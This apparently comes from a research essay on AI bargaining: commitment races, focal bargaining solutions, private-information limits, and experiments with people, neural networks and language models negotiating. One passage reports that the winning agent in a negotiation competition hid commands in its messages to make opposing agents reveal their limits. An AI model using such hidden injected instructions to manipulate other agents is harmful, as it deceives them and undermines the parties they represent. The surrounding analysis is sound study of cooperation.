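Other drivers can still take advantage of Alice. Suppose a responsive driver predicts that she will always Dare unless she learns about stubborn drivers. The responsive driver can then Dare to make her aware of them. If she Swerves as a result, she gets 1 instead of 5. The researchers who proposed open-minded updatelessness accept this risk, because Alice would have chosen the same policy if she had known about stubborn drivers all along. An agent could refuse to revise its policy whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable, but it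 would then crash into the drivers who really are stubborn.

Kokotajlo objected that this may only replace one race with another, since agents could compete to influence what others become aware of. Changing what Alice thinks she should have believed is probably harder than changing what she believes now, so agents may gain less from trying, though nobody has worked out how much less.

The approach also requires a way to choose the revised prior, and two agents who have thought of all the same possibilities may still disagree about how likely they are. For the two AI systems that disagreed about bullying, open-mindedness would help if one had never heard of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but it would not prevent the war if both knew about both solutions and each expected the other to give way.

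### Agents who cannot communicate

Some agents cannot read each other's programs or exchange offers, but they think so similarly that each one's choice is evidence about the other's. Treutlein asks how such agents could find a compromise. Like twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma, they may have good reason to cooperate. But they want different things, so each has to work out what cooperating would mean for the other.

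Suppose each of two agents can keep 1 unit of utility or give the other 3. If each weights its own utility four times as heavily as the other's, keeping counts for 4 and giving for 3, so both keep and each gets 1. If the weights are equal, both give and each gets 3.

The agents need not weight themselves equally to reach the Pareto frontier. If both count agent 1's utility four times as much as agent 2's, agent 1 keeps its unit and agent 2 gives. Agent 1 ends up with 4 and agent 2 with 0, which is also Pareto-optimal. Both agents generally need to use the same weights, but some differences are harmless in this example. If each weighted itself twice as much as the other, both would still give, because the other's gain of 3 would outweigh their own loss of 1, counted twice.

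Treutlein proves that when each agent can vary its contribution smoothly, agents always reach the Pareto frontier if they all maximize the same weighted sum of utilities, with every weight positive, and never reach it if they maximize differently weighted sums. The proof assumes that each agent's total utility is the sum of what every agent contributes to it, which excludes, for example, someone who cares about average happiness across the universe.

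In Treutlein's main example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each can spend resources on either person's goals. Alice values each unit spent on her goals at 1, but Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so s units spent by one person are worth √(2s) to him. If they spend everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. With this as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is for each to spend 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.85.

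Now suppose Alice and Bob each give their own goals more weight than this. Alice might spend only 0.5 on Bob's goals while he spends 4.06. Bob still gets 3.85, but Alice gets only about 10.4. Alice stops when further spending would still do Bob a lot of good, and Bob continues long after his spending has become inefficient.

The agents therefore need to arrive at the same weights without discussing them. Scaling everyone's utility to the same variance would settle the weights, but Treutlein gives an example in which this hurts one of the agents. Agent 1 can raise agent 2's utility by 3, which lowers its own by 1. Agent 2's only alternative to its usual action would lower its own utility by 1 and agent 1's by 3, so it has nothing to offer in return. Both agents' utilities have the same variance across the four possible outcomes, so this method gives them equal weight and requires agent 1 to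 help, which leaves agent 1 worse off by 1.

Treutlein suggests that agents choose a bargaining solution directly, and argues that the Nash solution could serve as a *focal point*, an option that people pick because they expect others to pick it too. The Nash solution rests on simple axioms, several models of negotiation lead to it, and agents elsewhere might well discover it first. He reports that searches for academic papers on noncooperative bargaining find more than ten times as many for the Nash solution as for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but admits that this may partly be because Nash is famous and his solution came first.

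He also argues that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution handles shared goals badly. Suppose three agents can gain a total of 1 by cooperating, and two of them have the same goal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half the gain to that shared goal and half to the third agent's goal. The Nash solution gives two thirds to the shared goal, or one third per agent.

These are reasonable grounds for favouring the Nash solution, and van Damme's argument also supports it, but none of them shows that other agents will choose it. Treutlein says that his case rests on psychological plausibility, not a game-theoretic proof. He also proves that when agents treat their own choices as evidence about the others', every Pareto improvement on an ordinary Nash equilibrium can be an equilibrium. Correlation between the agents' choices, like transparency in program games, therefore makes cooperation possible but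 doesn't determine its terms.

Even agents who all choose the Nash solution could calculate it differently. The solution depends on what happens if they disagree, and it isn't obvious what would count as disagreement when they never negotiate. With three or more agents, some may also do better by forming a smaller group that excludes the rest. The agents would then have to guess who belongs to which group.

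### Private information

So far the agents have mostly disagreed about how to divide a known gain, but they may also be unsure whether there is one. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under fairly general conditions, no procedure can guarantee that a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation will trade whenever both could gain.

Suppose a seller and a buyer each value an item at between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely and the two valuations independent. If they traded whenever the buyer valued the item more, they would make a combined gain of $16.67 on average. But a procedure that did this would have to give each of them a reason to be honest about their valuation.

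A buyer with a valuation of v dollars would trade with probability v/100. The buyer could pretend to value the item slightly less in order to pay less. To prevent this, the buyer's expected gain has to grow by v/100 dollars for each extra dollar of valuation. If a buyer with a valuation of zero must not lose, the buyer's expected gain is at least v²/200, which averages $16.67 over all valuations. By the same reasoning, the seller has to gain at least $16.67 on average. Together they need $33.33, twice what the trades produce. Unless an outsider pays the difference, they have to give up some worthwhile trades.

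The best the buyer and seller can do is to trade only when the buyer's valuation is at least $25 higher than the seller's. They then gain about $14.06 on average, or 27/32 of what they would gain by making every beneficial trade. They can achieve this with a simple auction in which both name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, the buyer offers two thirds of their valuation plus $8.33, and the seller asks for two thirds of theirs plus $25. If the seller's valuation is $40 and the buyer's is $60, the seller asks for $51.67 and the buyer offers $48.33, so they don't trade, even though both would have gained at a price of $50.

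Neither has made a mistake, since each knows the odds and plays a best response to the other's strategy. Having the same prior and playing the same equilibrium therefore doesn't solve the problem.

The ability to make binding commitments can even increase the loss. Wolitzky describes a seller who makes all the offers and places no value on the item, while the buyer's valuation is again anywhere from 0 to 100 dollars. A seller who can commit to a single price asks for $50 and sells half the time, so the two agents realize 75% of the possible gains. A seller who can't commit is tempted to cut the price after each refusal, and the buyer knows this and waits. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1%, in one equilibrium the seller opens at about $9 and cuts the price by 9% each round. The agents then realize about 95% of the possible gains, though the seller gets much less of them.

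If agents can prove their valuations, the assumption that either could pretend to have a different one no longer holds. A buyer with a low valuation would want to prove it to get a lower price. Silence would therefore suggest a high valuation, which would give buyers with slightly higher valuations a reason to prove theirs too, and so on. An agent can also choose to reveal its valuation only to a counterpart that has committed not to exploit it. Once the agents know that their valuations are $40 and $60, secrecy no longer stops them from trading, but they still have to choose a price between the two.

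The theorem also assumes that agents decide whether to take part after learning their own valuations. If they can commit before that, they can use a procedure under which they trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, and each expects to gain $8.33. A buyer who turns out to have no use for the item then loses $8.33 on average, as does a seller who turns out to value it at $100. An updateless agent would take part even after learning that it should expect such a loss, provided that it expected to gain under its prior. The theorem doesn't apply if everyone knows that some price would benefit both agents. If the buyer's valuation is certainly above $50 and the seller's is certainly below it, they can always trade at $50.

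### What evidence would settle the dispute

A convergence theorem would support Yudkowsky's side if it covered agents that start with different priors and choose when to stop learning and commit. It would have to show that the agents' demands become compatible before any of them commits irrevocably, even when each could gain by committing early. Proving that their beliefs eventually become accurate would not be enough.

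To find out how serious the race is, theorists need a model in which agents decide how long to think about each other before they commit. In Crawford's model, the agents make their demands at a fixed time, and in the contest over a prize, chance determines who is committed. A fuller model would weigh the bargaining power an agent loses by waiting against the mistakes it avoids, and would let the agent make partial commitments while it is still thinking. Theorists could also use it to test whether open-minded agents have to compete over what others become aware of.

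Other parts of the dispute depend on whom the agents expect to meet. In Chicken, always Daring is worthwhile if more than five in seven opponents give way, but not if those opponents follow Yudkowsky's policy. Researchers could estimate such proportions by observing how agents respond to unconditional demands, and could ask separately trained agents to choose a bargaining solution without communicating. These tests would be most informative with high stakes and unfamiliar opponents, because DiGiovanni objects that behaviour in ordinary negotiations may not carry over to such cases.

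## How people and AI agents bargain in experiments

People and AI systems already bargain, so researchers can observe how often they reach the Pareto frontier and which division they choose. Researchers can also learn which divisions stand out to bargainers and how bargainers end up without a deal, but they can't infer what would be rational from these choices, because neither laboratory subjects nor current language models are ideal expected-utility maximizers.

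### Equal money

In 1974 Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen tested Nash's axioms on thirty pairs of people, ten in each of three versions of a bargaining game. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all split it equally. Another ten also divided a dollar, but one player could take at most 60 cents, and all of these pairs split it equally too. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires an equal split in this second version, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the restricted player 37.5 cents.

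The last ten pairs divided chips worth twice as much money to one player as to the other. Every pair gave twice as many chips to the player whose chips were worth less, so both earned the same amount. If people care only about their own money and value it linearly, scale invariance requires them to take equal numbers of chips.

All thirty pairs reached the frontier, and scale invariance was the only axiom that failed. But splitting the money equally explains every result, so the pairs with restricted options may never have considered whether a lost option should matter. The chips are also not a clean test of scale invariance, because the utility of a player who dislikes inequality depends on what both players earn.

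Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf designed a better test in 1979. Their subjects divided 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a 1% chance of winning a personal prize. An expected-utility maximizer that cares only about its own prize values each ticket equally, whatever the prize and however much it dislikes risk. If the players can divide the tickets freely, the Nash solution therefore gives each 50.

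When each player knew only their own prize, most pairs settled at or near 50 tickets each. When both knew that one prize was $1.25 and the other $3.75, agreements moved toward giving the player with the smaller prize 75 tickets, which would give each player expected winnings of about 94 cents. Knowing the other player's prize doesn't change the division Nash's theory predicts, but it gave the subjects a second division that looked fair.

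Bargaining can go worse when two divisions look fair than when only one does. In 1982 Roth and Keith Murnighan used prizes of $20 and $5 and varied what each player knew about them. When the player with the $5 prize knew both prizes, agreements clustered around two divisions: 50 lottery tickets each, or 80 for the player with the $5 prize and 20 for the other, which gave both an expected $4. Each player could cite a principle to defend the division that favoured them, much like two agents with different fair points.

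In 1988, Roth, Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker studied the timing of agreements in several bargaining experiments with a fixed deadline. Many pairs agreed only in the last seconds, and some ran out of time. The terms varied much more from one experiment to the next than the timing did. Late agreements fit players who hold out in the hope that the other will give way, as in Chicken, but waiting is also sensible for someone who expects a late concession. The data can't always distinguish a player who meant to refuse from one who accepted too late.

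### Which axioms hold up

In 2020, Noemí Navarro and Róbert Veszteg tested a wider set of axioms on people who could bargain freely, without a fixed order of offers. Their data supported Pareto optimality, symmetry, independence and monotonicity, but contradicted scale invariance. The most common agreement was to split the money equally.

Some pairs chose equal division even when it left one player worse off than disagreement, which violates individual rationality. Equal division also violated *midpoint domination*, the requirement that each player do at least as well as they would on average if a coin toss decided who picks the outcome. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions meet both requirements as well as scale invariance, but they predicted the agreements poorly.

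On average, the rule that came closest was *deal-me-out*. The players split the money equally unless one of them could get more elsewhere, and then that player gets just enough to stay. Patient agents in the alternating-offers model, such as the firm and the worker, reach the same result when impatience is their only reason to settle. The match supports that model's treatment of outside options, but it would also occur if people simply liked equal splits and refused to take less than they could get elsewhere.

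### What people refuse

In ultimatum game experiments, some people give up money rather than accept an unequal offer. In a 2004 meta-analysis of 37 papers, Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and that responders rejected 16% of offers. A rejection leaves both players with nothing, which is as far from the frontier as possible. Responders rejected less often when the offer was a larger share and when more money was at stake.

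Colin Camerer's 2003 survey of such experiments found that responders reject offers below about 20% roughly half the time. A proposer who offers $2 out of $10 and faces a 50% chance of rejection expects $4, a dollar less than from an even split. Under Yudkowsky's schedule of graded refusals, the same offer would give the proposer $4.98 on average. People therefore reject low offers more often than is needed to make them unprofitable. They may do so out of anger or a dislike of inequality, so their refusals don't show that they follow a policy chosen in advance.

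### Learning agents with different fairness criteria

People in one laboratory usually share a culture, which may be why an equal split of money is so prominent. Separately trained AI systems might not share such a standard. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) created this situation in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, using small neural networks that learned by trial and error.

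In one experimental game, two agents repeatedly choose between two options. If both choose the first, one agent gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose the second, each gets 2, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. The utilitarian solution is (4, 1), the egalitarian solution is (2, 2), and the Nash solution is a coin toss between them, with expected payoffs of (3, 1.5). Agents trained on different criteria often failed to choose the same option, although each knew the other's payoffs. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents cooperated.

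In a more complex game, the agents moved around a grid and collected coins. Some coins took both agents to collect, but one agent gained more from them. The other coins were for one agent alone. Stastny and colleagues trained some agents to maximize the total payoff and others to give up some of it for equality. They scored each pairing from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best result under either criterion. Two agents trained to maximize the total scored 0.82, and two trained to favor equality scored 0.95.

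A mixed pair scored 0.12 in one assignment of roles and 0.92 when the roles were reversed. This is probably because the criteria clash only when the agent seeking equality gains less from the joint coins. That agent then takes some coins for itself, and its partner punishes this as cheating. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems similarly go to war because they disagree about what counts as bullying.

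Stastny and colleagues also built flexible agents that could switch criteria when they noticed that a partner followed a different one. Replacing one agent in the worst pairing with a flexible agent raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent they replaced. But a flexible agent gives way to a partner that follows only one criterion, so inflexible partners can exploit it. The experiment shows one way bargaining can fail, but it doesn't show how likely that failure is, because the experimenters chose the criteria themselves.

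### How far language models fall short of the frontier

Language models learn from similar texts, so they may share more conventions than these small networks did. They can also explain their demands and make counteroffers. Three studies compare the joint gain from the models' deals with the largest joint gain available.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used a job-offer exercise from business-school negotiation courses. The recruiter and the candidate each had private preferences over several terms. Students negotiated in 23 pairs, and each language model negotiated with a copy of itself.

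In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave groups of three players coloured chips to trade. Everyone valued green chips at 50 cents, but each player had private values for the other colours. The players made nine proposals in all. After 216 people had played for money, language models played from the same starting positions.

In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate purchases, rides, food deliveries and apartment rentals. The models agreed on a price and other terms, such as the length of a lease.

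| Task | Bargainers | Share of the largest joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| Job offer (Zhu and colleagues) | business students | 87% |
| | GPT-5 | 96% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% |
| Trading three colours of chips (Qian and colleagues) | people | 59% |
| | GPT-4o | 62% |
| Purchases and rentals, agreed deals only (Liu and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67% |
| | InternVL3-38B | 57% |

These percentages depend at least as much on the task as on the bargainer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is newer than GPT-5, but most of its negotiations involved several buyers, sellers or products. With several buyers or sellers, a model could lose joint gain by dealing with the wrong partner, even if it negotiated well. Zhu and colleagues excluded models that couldn't complete a valid agreement in the job-offer exercise, so their results describe only models that had already passed a test on the same task.

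The chip game's benchmark is deliberately out of reach. It assumes that someone who knows every player's values can allocate the chips, whereas Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem suggests that bargainers with private values will miss some worthwhile trades. A program written for the game achieved 74% to 80% of the benchmark when it played copies of itself. It calculated which proposal would gain it the most, given what others might accept, and accepted any offer that left it better off. Accepting any gain worked well among copies, but a partner that knew the program did this could offer it almost nothing and still get a deal.

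In the rental and sales tasks, the models almost always reached a deal. At most 8.2% of their negotiations ran out of time, and on average they finished within seven of the twenty available rounds. But even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reached the frontier most often, came within 5% of the largest joint gain in only 21.2% of its deals.

This loss comes from the terms other than price, since raising the price takes from the buyer exactly what it gives the seller. Splitting the difference on those other terms is usually a mistake. Suppose each extra month on a lease is worth 10 dollars to the landlord and costs the tenant 4. They should choose the longest possible lease and lower the rent to compensate the tenant. If they compromise on a lease six months shorter, they lose 36 dollars between them.

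*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) suggests that systems trained on human negotiations copy people's tendency to accept an early agreement instead of looking for a better one. This may be part of the explanation, but GPT-5 did better than the business students on the same exercise. Simple planning aids helped weaker negotiators. When Zhu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 keep track of the other side's preferences and plan each round, its share rose from 80% to 90%, while GPT-5's share hardly changed.

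### Failing to agree at all

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition that resembled a program game. The 253 entrants wrote instructions for a negotiating agent, and every agent negotiated with every other, for about 120,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came from the instructions.

About 68% of the negotiations over a price ended in a deal, as did 69% of those over several terms. When agents agreed on several terms, the total value of their deals typically varied by only about 2%, so joint gains depended mostly on whether they agreed at all. The failure rate depends on who entered, though, and at least one entrant told their agent to be the worst negotiator possible.

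The competition also shows that holding out for better terms can leave an agent worse off. Vaccaro and colleagues rated the warmth of each set of instructions from 0 to 100. In negotiations over several terms, agents whose instructions rated 50 higher earned about 30 points less per deal, out of roughly 1,800. But they reached deals more often and, counting the negotiations that failed, earned about 130 points more per negotiation. This is a correlation across instructions that differed in many ways, so warmth may not account for the whole difference.

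The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal what they would accept, then resisted any terms worse for itself. This trick has no counterpart in human bargaining. Unlike in a program game, only one side could read the other, and it used that advantage to take a larger share.

### Which divisions language models choose

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 standard games, including the Nash demand game. When different models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the pie. Anthropic's models demanded between 32% and 41%.

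Modest demands avoid clashes but can waste part of the pie. If two agents each demand 41% and get what they asked for, 18% goes to nobody. The averages don't show how often individual demands clashed, and the models usually played ten rounds with the same partner, so they could adjust. Still, the averages suggest that current models are more likely to ask for too little than to race to claim most of the pie.

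How often a model cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma poorly predicted how much it demanded when bargaining. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Affonso found no matching difference in the models' demands. This fits the theory, since two sides that both want to cooperate must still decide how to divide the gains.

Models that reach the frontier don't necessarily settle near the middle of it. Liu and colleagues counted a deal as fair if the product of the two sides' shares of the largest joint gain was at least 0.20, which on the frontier allows splits as unequal as 72 to 28. Even so, only 8.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's deals were both fair and close to the frontier, so most of its efficient deals were more lopsided than this. GPT-5.4 reached the frontier less often, in 14.5% of its deals, but 8.1% of all its deals were both fair and efficient.

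People and models don't reliably split the gain equally either. Zhu and colleagues found that when GPT-5 and business students negotiated the price of a property, GPT-5 got 60% of the gain and the students 40%. When they negotiated a job offer with several terms, the students got 54%, but the difference from an even split could easily be due to chance. The students had by then received extra coaching for that kind of negotiation, so we can't tell whether the coaching or the task explains their larger share.

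People seem to equalize whatever both sides can see, whether that is chips, tickets or money. In the chip game, where players couldn't see each other's values, they tended to propose trading chips one for one, even though a chip could be worth up to ten times as much to one player as to another. Roth and Malouf's subjects likewise divided the tickets about equally when they didn't know each other's prizes.

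Groups of GPT-4o copies gained about as much as the human groups but bargained differently. A copy often offered more chips than it asked for, sometimes five for one, and the other copies usually accepted. Qian and colleagues never mixed people and models in one group, but a model this generous would probably do much worse against a partner that took advantage of it.

### Capability, information and commitment

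The models in these studies date from 2024 to early 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the reported failure rates may overstate how often current models fail. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares models in supply-chain negotiations with private information and finds that more capable ones realize more of the available gain and are better at avoiding contracts that leave them worse off than no deal.

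Better models don't always make good use of information about the other side. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), all 13 models tested captured less of the gain when the other side's messages contained useful clues. The leading models' estimates of the other side also did not improve over ten rounds. If this persists, letting such agents learn more about each other before they bargain may do little to make their demands compatible.

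Almost none of these experiments lets agents make binding commitments before they talk, although the theory of commitment races is about such commitments. DiGiovanni describes plans at the Center on Long-Term Risk to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and whether they think of such improvements when these would clearly help. The tests will start with conversations and then cover negotiations in which models delegate to other agents. In informal trials, researchers there have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. DiGiovanni is unsure how well such results will apply to future systems.
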